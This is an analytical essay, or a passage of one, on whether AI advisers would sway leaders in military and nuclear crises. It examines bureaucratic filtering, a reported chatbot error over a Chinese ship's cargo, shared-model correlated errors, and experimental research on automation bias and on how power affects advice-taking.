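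These cases are awkward for the skeptics because Zardari and Duda did what skeptics expect of leaders in a crisis. They took a personal call and spoke without waiting for a staff paper. A secure government hotline is much harder to fake than an ordinary phone call or a messaging account, so the risk of impersonation is greatest in the informal contacts that bypass the most bureaucracy.

Officials can also lie over direct channels. In October 2022 Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that this campaign, which also used deepfakes, risked a war between Russia and NATO. Western governments were able to reject the claim quickly because they had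 other sources of information about Ukraine.

A fake could also influence a leader who knows it is false. The European Leadership Network describes how social media added to the confusion in the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when leaders felt they had to manage public expectations. If millions of people believe a fake video of an atrocity, a prime minister may find it harder to offer a concession by phone.

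Someone has to tell the leader whether a recording is genuine, perhaps with the help of detection software. An AI's assessment could then determine whether he makes a call or believes one he has just received. The harm a deepfake does, however, is not evidence that leaders listen to AI advisers.

### The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents

After the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel of communication for incidents involving AI. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They had very little to build on, since their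 last official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), was in May 2024.

The channel is meant to let either side quickly warn the other about a serious incident. One reason to want such a channel, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, is that a government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country to be a likely trigger. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in the same article that news of an incident affecting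 nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

The U.S.-China AI incident channel still seems to be a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent described it as something the two countries intended to set up. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI risks when he met Trump nine days later. By late November there was no public sign that the channel was working. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Most hotlines likewise depend on officials to decide what counts as an emergency and to tell the leader that he should call.

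### What a call can replace

A call is most useful when the adversary says something he would not say if he were planning to attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a president thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack and calls the adversary, who denies planning one. If 99 percent of leaders with no plan to attack would deny it, and 90 percent of those with a plan would too, the denial should lower the president's estimate only to about 19 percent. If the adversary instead offers to pull his bombers back from their forward bases, which 60 percent of peaceful leaders and 10 percent of attackers would do, the estimate should fall to 4 percent.

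A president who trusts the adversary personally will give the denial more credit than this, rightly or wrongly. For everyone else, the offer is worth more than the denial, but only if the bombers then move. Somebody has to check satellite images to see whether they did, and AI may well review those images first. In this example, the call removes the need to forecast what the adversary would accept, but it makes the president more dependent on surveillance.

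A direct channel is most likely to displace an AI adviser when the leader knows what he is prepared to offer but not what the adversary will agree to, and the adversary answers in time. Those conditions roughly held on October 27, 1962. An AI's estimate of Khrushchev's intentions would have been of little use to Kennedy once he had Khrushchev's reply.

A direct channel mostly shifts AI's influence to how staff prepare for the call and interpret the answer. Staff might ask a model for talking points, or for a list of concessions the other side could accept. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign leaders. An analyst who rehearses a conversation with one could give the president a misleading idea of which offers are worth making. Johnson had Thompson to check one Russian word in 1967, but a president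 who relied on a model's translation might not know which word to question.

AI could also affect whether a leader or commander calls at all. General Milley told Congress in 2021 that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. He called because intelligence indicated that the Chinese were worried about an attack. If an AI summary had left out that intelligence, he might not have called.

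## Does bureaucracy dilute an AI's influence or pass it on?

Very little reaches a president as it was first written. An analyst's draft goes to a supervisor, then to other offices that have to agree to it, and then to an aide who shortens it. Skeptics expect an AI's contribution to lose most of its influence along the way. That depends on whether the people who handle the draft question its content or only repackage it.

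### How friction weakens advice

Suppose a model at the Defense Intelligence Agency forecasts that an adversary will fire on a blockading fleet within 48 hours. The CIA, which has its own view of that adversary, asks for the evidence. American analysts are supposed to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty, and citing the model's output does neither. The State Department's analysts agree to sign only if "will" becomes "could". Another agency has an intercept that would support the forecast but withholds it to protect the source. The White House aide who summarizes the resulting paper has room for one line, so the president reads that officials disagree about whether the adversary might fire, which he would probably have assumed anyway.

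The same process would weaken a human analyst's forecast, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone distrusting AI. But it assumes that agencies compete over the same questions, which they may do less in a crisis than people think.

The political scientist Graham Allison developed a well-known theory that officials' recommendations follow the interests of their agencies, so diplomats favor diplomacy and defense officials favor force. Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers University, tested this theory against 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when a president and his advisers considered using force abroad. He used only memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended, 382 documents in all, and split them into 5,404 statements by 176 people.

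Schub classified 475 passages by hand according to whether they dealt mainly with an adversary's military, such as the size and location of its forces, or mainly with its politics, such as its leader's support at home or willingness to endure a war. He then trained a program to sort the rest, and in tests it matched his coding 88 percent of the time. He measured uncertainty by counting words from a list of 96, such as "approximately" and "possibility." He judged for himself whether State or Defense wanted the more aggressive policy in each crisis.

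The State Department was about 60 percent more likely than other agencies to concentrate on the adversary's politics. This result was not statistically significant when Schub compared agencies within the same crisis, but a finer measure of the same thing was. State's officials also sounded less sure, with words of uncertainty making up 5.6 percent of what they told presidents, against 5.0 percent for everyone else. Allison's theory did a poor job of predicting policy positions. State and civilian Defense officials took much the same position in nearly half the crises. Defense was more aggressive in 30 percent and State in 25 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

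Agencies therefore seem to differ more in what they know than in what they want, which supports the skeptical case less than open rivalry would. If only the State Department follows the factions inside an adversary's government, the Pentagon may not notice when a model has misread them. Political judgments are also harder to check than missile counts.

AI could also remove a useful signal by making every agency's papers sound equally confident. Before the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the country, while Thomas Mann of the State Department warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain". A president who heard both could tell which question his government couldn't answer. But the average difference Schub measured is small, at about six words in a thousand,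 and his records show what advisers told presidents but not what presidents did with it.

### Whether agencies can check one another

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost asks why some governments blunder into conflicts more often than others. By his count, since the Second World War states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the crises they started. He argues that their leaders often lacked information that someone in their own government had. Pakistan's diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the Kargil incursion of 1999. When Jawaharlal Nehru set up outposts on the disputed border with China in 1961, his defense advisers feared that India couldn't hold them.

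Jost sorts governments by how information travels inside them. In an integrated system, agencies have regular access to the leader and can see and dispute each other's reports. In a siloed system, such as Pakistan's in the 1990s, agencies can reach the leader but have few ways to share information with each other. In a fragmented system, the leader keeps agencies at a distance, as Nikita Khrushchev did with his foreign ministry and the KGB for much of his rule. Using data on governments around the world from 1946 to 2015, Jost finds that states with integrated systems do best in crises.

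He was writing about human officials, but the types suggest that what happens to an AI's mistake depends on the system. In an integrated system, another agency has the access and motive to find it. In a siloed system, one agency can send it straight to the leader under its own name, without anyone who knows better reading it. In a fragmented system, the agencies' AI would have little effect because the leader hears little from the agencies, though he might use a chatbot himself. The skeptics' argument about friction is therefore most convincing for integrated systems. Even Washington doesn't always have one in practice. George W. Bush limited the State Department's part in the deliberations before the Iraq war, and Schub thinks this helps explain why Bush misjudged Iraqi politics so badly.

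Bureaucratic friction can also distort messages as well as weaken them. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost 2025) uses India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965 to show how a government's own bureaucracy can garble what it is trying to tell an adversary. An estimate could be garbled in the same way as it moves up to a leader, who might then act on something no analyst or model had concluded.

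### Advisers who can hurt a president

Elizabeth Saunders's *The Insiders' Game* (2024) examines how American presidents dealt with their advisers, legislators and military leaders in decisions about the use of force, from the Cold War through the war in Afghanistan. Her main finding is that these insiders constrain a president more than voters do. He has to bargain for their support, and they can help him start or prolong a war the public doesn't want, or push him to end one. Voters usually learn that a war is going badly when insiders begin to disagree in public. She also thinks the bargaining tends to favor hawks, since a president with a dovish reputation needs their backing to avoid looking weak.

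If Saunders is right, a human adviser carries weight partly because of what he could do if the president ignored him. He could resign, leak the disagreement to a newspaper, testify against the policy in Congress or turn allies against the president. In late 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were worried about the strain of sending more troops to Iraq. George W. Bush sent them, but he also agreed to enlarge the Army and the Marine Corps. A chatbot that raised the same worry would have had no leverage to win such a concession.

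An AI can't do any of these things unless a person adopts its view, but people do adopt views they read. If a defense secretary takes a model's forecast as his own and tells the president he would resign over it, the forecast carries the secretary's full political weight. Saunders's argument is therefore a good reason to expect little influence from an AI that a president consults directly, but a much weaker reason to dismiss one that his cabinet consults.

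The power to punish also explains only part of why presidents listen to advisers. Cyrus Vance told Jimmy Carter in April 1980 that he would resign over the plan to rescue American hostages in Iran, but Carter went ahead. The analysts who identified the missile sites in Cuba in 1962 had no political power over John F. Kennedy, but their findings shaped his decisions that week.

Autocrats who distrust their generals may prefer an adviser that can't hurt them, and so may other leaders. Jost argues that the arrangements that give a leader the best information also strengthen officials who might oppose him or remove him from office, and that many leaders accept worse information in return for safety. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes leaders who depend on advisers but design procedures to limit their influence. Such a leader might listen to an AI more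 than to his foreign ministry because the AI can't hurt him, although Saunders's argument suggests he would listen to it less for that same reason.

### The general who advised against an alert

Sometimes the friction in a bureaucracy is one person who doubts what he is reading. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and the United States was about to station missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. According to Brookings, NATO forces put dummy warheads on aircraft, Soviet intelligence could not tell that they were fake, and Soviet forces began to ready real ones. American intelligence saw this, but Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general who handled intelligence for the American air forces in Europe, advised his superiors not to respond by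 arming aircraft with real warheads, and they didn't.

Skeptics can fairly cite Perroots as proof that officials don't automatically escalate when they receive an alarming report. The Brookings essay suggests that an AI would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert, but Perroots could have rejected that recommendation.

Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known what he learned afterward. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the officers involved had been right by instinct and had lacked good guidance. Some of the alarming intelligence had not reached Perroots, and that friction may have helped. A system that gathered every warning sign would have given him a fuller picture and possibly led him to a worse decision. Historians also disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were, so it is hard to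 say what Perroots prevented.

### How an AI's answer becomes an agency's report

Bureaucracy can also give an AI's claim more weight, contrary to what skeptics expect. A chatbot's answer is recognizable as such on a screen, but once an analyst puts it into a numbered report, it looks like the analyst's finding. The analyst's command distributes the report, and the next office receives it as the command's. A briefer then tells a general that "intelligence indicates" something. Without anyone lying, at each step the reader knows less about where the claim came from, and the claim carries a more senior name.

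Each office may also assume that the previous one checked. Suppose an error passes through four offices, each with an even chance of catching it if it checks the original material. If all four check independently, the error survives one time in sixteen. If only the first checks and the rest trust it, the error survives half the time and arrives with four endorsements. The chance of catching an error therefore depends on how many people check the original material, and the number who handle the paper is a poor guide to that.

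The clearest reported example comes from a story that Lillis and Cohen broke for CNN on September 18, 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, which had come from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

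The analyst did not catch the mistake. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable, and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate.

The military then moved to intercept the ship, according to four sources cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on.

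This whole account comes from sources CNN did not name, and the US government has not publicly confirmed it. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN's questions. The reporters could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that CNN's story did not specify where the ship was headed. Articles in other outlets retell CNN's story, which makes the case look better confirmed than it is.

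The case was also far from a nuclear decision. No head of government is known to have decided on the operation, and nobody is reported to have considered a nuclear order. One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest.

The chatbot seems to have had a good deal of influence at first, since an analyst who read the manifest correctly would have given commanders no reason to send up aircraft. But it did not affect the final outcome, because nobody boarded the ship.

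Skeptics can point out that the system worked. Officials looked harder at the reason for a dangerous act as they got closer to it, and a president deciding on nuclear use would presumably look harder still. Their opponents can reply that the error passed through at least one command and led others to put aircraft in the air before anyone caught it. Apparently nobody along the way had asked where the claim about the cargo came from. If the officers had been responding to a missile warning, they might not have had time to check.

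Which reading is right depends on why officials took another look. If a rule requires them to review the intelligence before they board a foreign ship, this kind of friction would probably stop the next error too, but if one officer happened to wonder about it, the error was caught mostly by luck. The published accounts don't make clear which happened, and what they report about checking in general is discouraging. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before acting on it. Veteran intelligence officials said that AI adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

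One source also said that the ship was not an isolated case. But such stories can't give an error rate, because reporters don't hear about the chatbot mistakes that an analyst's supervisor catches informally, and the mistakes that nobody catches stay in the files as ordinary intelligence.

Friction can also stop corrections. Investigators of the February 2026 strike on the Iranian school in Minab found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that some of its systems did not communicate with each other, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. A vital fact got lost while the target stayed on the list, which does not fit skeptics' tendency to describe bureaucracy as a filter that removes bad advice. In the case of the ship, a false claim moved quickly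 because it arrived in the expected format.

### When five agencies rely on one model

A president who distrusts one agency's report can ask whether other agencies agree. Their agreement should reassure him more if they reached it separately.

Suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an adversary is preparing to attack. He has five agencies. Each would warn him 80 percent of the time if the adversary were preparing an attack and, wrongly, 20 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from one agency therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by four. (The numbers are invented, and real agencies are not this uniform.)

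The odds start at 1 to 9. If all five agencies warn him after working independently, each warning multiplies the odds by four, for a total factor of 1,024. The odds become about 114 to 1, so he should put the probability at 99 percent. But if all five took their answer from the same model, and that model is exactly as accurate as one agency, the five warnings count as one. The odds then rise only to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent.

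He will rarely know which situation he is in. The table shows what he should believe after five warnings if he thinks there is some chance that all five agencies relied on one model.

| Chance that all five relied on one model | Probability of attack after five warnings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even a small suspicion that the agencies share a model makes their agreement much weaker evidence of an attack. When no attack is coming, five independent agencies would all give a false warning only about three times in 10,000, while five agencies relying on the same model would do so 2,000 times in 10,000. So even if sharing is uncommon, it will account for almost all the cases in which all five are wrong together.

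The same reasoning makes a lone dissenter more valuable. Suppose four agencies that used the model warn of an attack, while the State Department, relying on its own analysts, sees no sign of one. A president who treated all five judgments as independent would put the probability of an attack at 88 percent. But the four warnings share a model and should count as only one. State's judgment is just as reliable, so it cancels them out, and the president should return to his initial estimate of 10 percent. If the bureaucracy pressed State to drop its dissent so that the agencies could submit an agreed paper, he would lose the best evidence he had.

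Keren Yarhi-Milo has warned about agencies that all use the same models. Her warning is awkward for the skeptics, because competition between agencies is supposed to catch what one agency gets wrong. Jost's integrated systems do well because agencies with different knowledge and different views of the world argue with each other. If they all consult the same model before they meet, they may have less to argue about.

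Governments made this mistake before they had AI advisers. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the claim rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the Americans knew mostly through German reports. Nearly a hundred reports had come from him, which made the evidence look plentiful, but he had invented the story. Human analysts also read the same intercepts and attend the same schools, so the 99 percent in the table was never realistic for them either. Sharing an AI model would make their judgments even less independent.

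Outsiders can't easily tell how much American agencies rely on the same AI models. The Pentagon buys from several companies. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, it reportedly arranged to use SpaceXAI's Grok in February 2026 and made agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. But Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Two agencies with differently named systems could therefore be using the same model.

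Using different models would help less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Those were exam-style questions, not intelligence problems. But if models also tend to make the same mistakes when reading a cargo manifest, an officer who checked the Chinese ship with a second chatbot might have received the same false answer. Calling someone who knew what the listed parts were for would have been a better check.

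## Do people discount a machine's advice or rely on it too much?

At each office an AI's estimate passes through, someone has to decide how far to believe it. Skeptics expect people to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative (algorithm aversion), while their opponents expect people to rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias). Researchers have found some of both. In their experiments, how much people rely on advice often depends less on whether the adviser is a machine than on how good they think it is and how sure they are of their own judgment.

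### How researchers measure the effect of advice

In most of these experiments a participant makes a judgment, receives advice, and then makes the judgment again. For example, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, asked 63 students to estimate the tuition fees of seven American universities. They then showed the students what were supposedly another student's estimates and let them revise their own. When the judgments are numbers, researchers can calculate the "weight of advice":

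weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent, an AI adviser estimates 70 percent, and the leader then moves to 35 percent. He has moved 15 of the 50 points between them, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored the AI and 1 if he had adopted its figure. The students' average was 0.45, although the estimates they saw were the correct fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

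If the leader and the AI are equally well informed, he will usually do best to split the difference between their estimates, which means giving the AI's a weight of 0.5. He should give it less weight if he knows more than the AI and more if he knows less, so a weight below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean he is too stubborn. But people generally give others' advice less weight than would make them most accurate.

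Averages can also mislead. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, cite earlier research in which people tended to ignore the advice, move halfway toward it, or adopt it completely. Ten leaders with an average weight of 0.3 could therefore be four who stayed at 20 percent and six who moved to 45 percent, with nobody at 35. In a real crisis each side has one leader, so the average is a poor guide to what that leader will do.

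The formula also does not measure whether advice changed a decision. If the leader would put his bombers on alert only when an attack seemed more likely than not, moving from 20 to 35 percent would not change his decision. If he had started at 45 percent and given the same advice the same weight of 0.3, he would have reached 52.5 percent and ordered the alert.

The method also misses two kinds of influence that matter a great deal to the skeptics' opponents. One is advice that agrees with the leader. If he starts at 70 percent and the AI's forecast is also 70 percent, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure the influence even if the agreement makes him much surer and ends his hesitation. The other is influence on the first estimate. If the leader's initial 20 percent came from a summary drafted by a model, and he then ignores the same model's forecast of 70 percent, an experimenter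 who measures only his response to the forecast would record a weight of zero.

### The public and the professionals

Ordinary people are often willing to take advice from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people identical advice and found that they relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

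According to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), an account of a briefing by Jennifer Logg, these professionals worked in national security. That makes the result more useful to the skeptics than most laboratory findings, because such people write the assessments leaders read. But comparing professionals with lay people can't show that the professionals disliked algorithms in particular. Someone who forecasts for a living may be just as slow to accept a colleague's number. If so, an AI would face the same resistance as any human analyst, and the skeptics would need another reason to expect it to carry less weight.

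Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

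If officials follow the same pattern, a president who has used a chatbot for a few months may be easier to mislead than one who never has. The pattern also seems to conflict with Horowitz's later forecast that people will trust military AI too much at first. The experiment is not evidence for that forecast, but both could be right, because the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge at one time, while the forecast is about how trust in a technology changes over many years.

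### The test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. Unlike most of those 9,000 adults, the cadets might one day identify aircraft for their country's armed forces. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course to take part, and 236 completed the survey. For comparison, they used the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

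Each participant saw pictures of aircraft and had to identify each one as their own country's or an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds a teammate then gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

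The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. They randomly varied whether its advice was right.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
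| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the comparison group to make a mistake by following the AI. Adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it, the two groups' rates have margins of error that do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the comparison group). Still, the cadets' result rests on only 20 mistakes. The paper's summary statistics also put the overall switching rates at 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the comparison group, about twice the rates in the table,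 so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the difference, but don't claim to have shown this. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to work with it. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group and were more enthusiastic about its benefits. But they were more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

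The cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, while the comparison group was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. People who can recognize the aircraft themselves have less reason to change their answer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

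The comparison group also took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task doesn't depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They may be right, but many people have used a chatbot for the first time since 2022, and Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that a little experience can make people more prone to automation bias. A comparison group surveyed in 2025 might have done better or worse than this one.

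The study also reports that the cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 45.1 percent. These figures, which skeptics could cite as evidence of widespread algorithm aversion, are probably far too high, because they seem to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of all rounds, which should give roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, so it can't have excluded many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

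Neither group changed its answers significantly more often when the adviser was described as an AI than when it was described as a human analyst. This counts against both the skeptics who expect officers to dismiss advice because a machine produced it and the opponents who expect officers to be in awe of it. The description of the adviser's testing affected the cadets much more. They changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the testing was extensive.

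Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. It is sensible to trust a system more if somebody has tested it, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as extensively tested was wrong about as often as one that was not. The cadets had no way of knowing this. Their caution would therefore have protected them less well from a bad system with a good reputation than from a system with a poor reputation.

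This fits a broader pattern in research on advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. Information suggesting that the adviser was good was the only factor examined that independently predicted how much weight people gave to the advice. An agency's name on a report is such information, and so was the standard format that carried the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship.

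### Why powerful people take less advice

Skeptics can find better support in research on power. See and colleagues tested whether people who feel powerful take less advice, and whether confidence explains it. In their first study, coworkers of 208 incoming business students rated how open the students were to other people's opinions. Students who reported having more power at work received slightly lower ratings. They were also more confident in their own judgment, which accounted for much of the relationship.

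A survey can't show that power caused the difference, so See and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. All the participants then saw another person's estimates, which were again correct, and could revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 among those who had written about meals. An experiment with 126 students and real advice of varying quality gave similar averages of 0.19 with high power and 0.25 with low power.

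In that last experiment, the high-power group's final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. The paper's abstract reports that power made people less accurate, but the difference does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

The effect of power on advice-taking looks modest when applied to the leader who starts at 20 percent and receives advice of 70 percent. He would end at 29 percent if he gave the advice the high-power group's weight, and at 34 percent if he gave it the low-power group's. Power made people discount the advice more, but on average they still moved toward it.

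Tost and colleagues found much larger effects with similar methods. In one of their experiments, with 132 students, the average weight on advice was 0.14 for people who had written about having power and 0.63 for people who had written about lacking it. With those weights, the same leader would end at 27 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. The high-power group also took no notice of expertise. They completely ignored 68 percent of the advice from inexperienced advisers and 76 percent from experienced ones, compared with 23 percent and 9 percent in the low-power group.

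These larger figures need some caution. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes concerns about the papers co-written by Gino, one of this paper's three authors. Some of her co-authors responded by setting up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in those papers came from, and it attributes the data for all four studies in this paper to Gino. The website publishes co-authors' answers without vetting them, and the listing does not show that anything is wrong with the paper. But the smaller effects reported by See and colleagues, in a paper Gino did not co-write, are a safer basis for an argument about presidents.

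Tost and colleagues found that powerful people felt competitive toward expert advisers, which made them more confident and less willing to listen. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, they gave more weight to experts than to novices. The same explanation could make a president more or less receptive to AI. He might see a model as his own tool and feel no need to compete with it, or he might resent software that everyone around him calls smarter than he is. These studies don't show which is more likely, because nobody in them received advice that they thought came from a machine.

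There is also evidence that real officials are too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. As a group they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to believing false statements. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) notes that the sample included many high-ranking people and that civilians and military officers shared the bias.

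The survey gave these officials no advice, so it did not measure how they would have used it. But if confidence makes powerful people ignore advice, overconfident officials are likely to ignore too much of it, including an AI's. Their overconfidence could be reduced, though. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, so a government that wanted its staff to be more open to outside estimates could probably make some progress.

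### What power does to advice that has already got in

See and Morrison's *Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, a New York University business school summary of research by See and colleagues, gives "presidents of countries" as an example of powerful people who tend to ignore advice. The participants in the research were students, young professionals and members of an online panel. In the experiments, they were made to feel powerful by writing for a few minutes about a time when they'd had power. A president has real power every day, which could make the effect stronger. But he also has a staff of advisers and often asks for advice, whereas the participants received a stranger's estimates without asking.

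Even if the finding does apply to presidents, it supports the skeptics only when a leader recognizes advice as coming from someone or something else. People in these experiments formed a view, saw that another person disagreed, and defended their own. That roughly describes a president who is told that an AI's assessment contradicts his own, but not one who has absorbed an AI-written summary into his own understanding.

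In that second case, power could increase the AI's influence. Suppose AI-assisted briefings have led a president to put the chance of an attack at 50 percent, and he regards this as his own view. An experienced diplomat then tells him it is 10 percent. If he gave the diplomat's estimate the low-power group's weight of 0.28, he would lower his own to about 39 percent. With the high-power group's weight of 0.19, he would lower it only to about 42 percent. His confidence would make him less responsive to the person best placed to correct the AI's contribution. The difference is only three points here, but skeptics expect a leader's self-confidence to reduce the AI's influence.

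The same research also gives no reason to think that power makes leaders discount AI advice more than human advice. A leader who discounts everyone's advice also discounts the human analyst's, so if an AI replaced that analyst, he might give its advice no less weight. The skeptics need evidence that he would trust a machine less than a person, and the West Point experiment found no such preference among cadets.

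Personal relationships may give human advisers an advantage that a test with anonymous teammates couldn't detect. In *Trust is a two-way street*, Haran and Weisel (2025) argue from research on human advisers that those who trust others are more persuasive. A model has no obvious way to convince a president that it trusts him, so this favors a confidant over a chatbot, though the chatbot's advice could still reach the president through a confidant who had consulted it.

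### From identifying aircraft to nuclear choices

The West Point cadets were about 23 years old on average. They made ten judgments in a row, with seconds to look at each picture, and earned a tiny amount of course credit whether they were right or wrong. A president facing a nuclear threat is probably decades older, may never have made such a decision before, and could be responsible for millions of deaths. The cadets' 8.3 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a president would follow a machine's wrong advice.

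The task matters at least as much as the person. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the wing and tail. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. Nobody could verify the advice in these rounds, so Kahn and colleagues left them out when they measured automation bias. Most questions that a leader would put to an AI adviser, such as whether an adversary is bluffing, resemble the harder rounds because he can't check the answer by looking at a picture. The cadets' good results come from rounds in which they could check the advice, which is when over-reliance is easiest to avoid.

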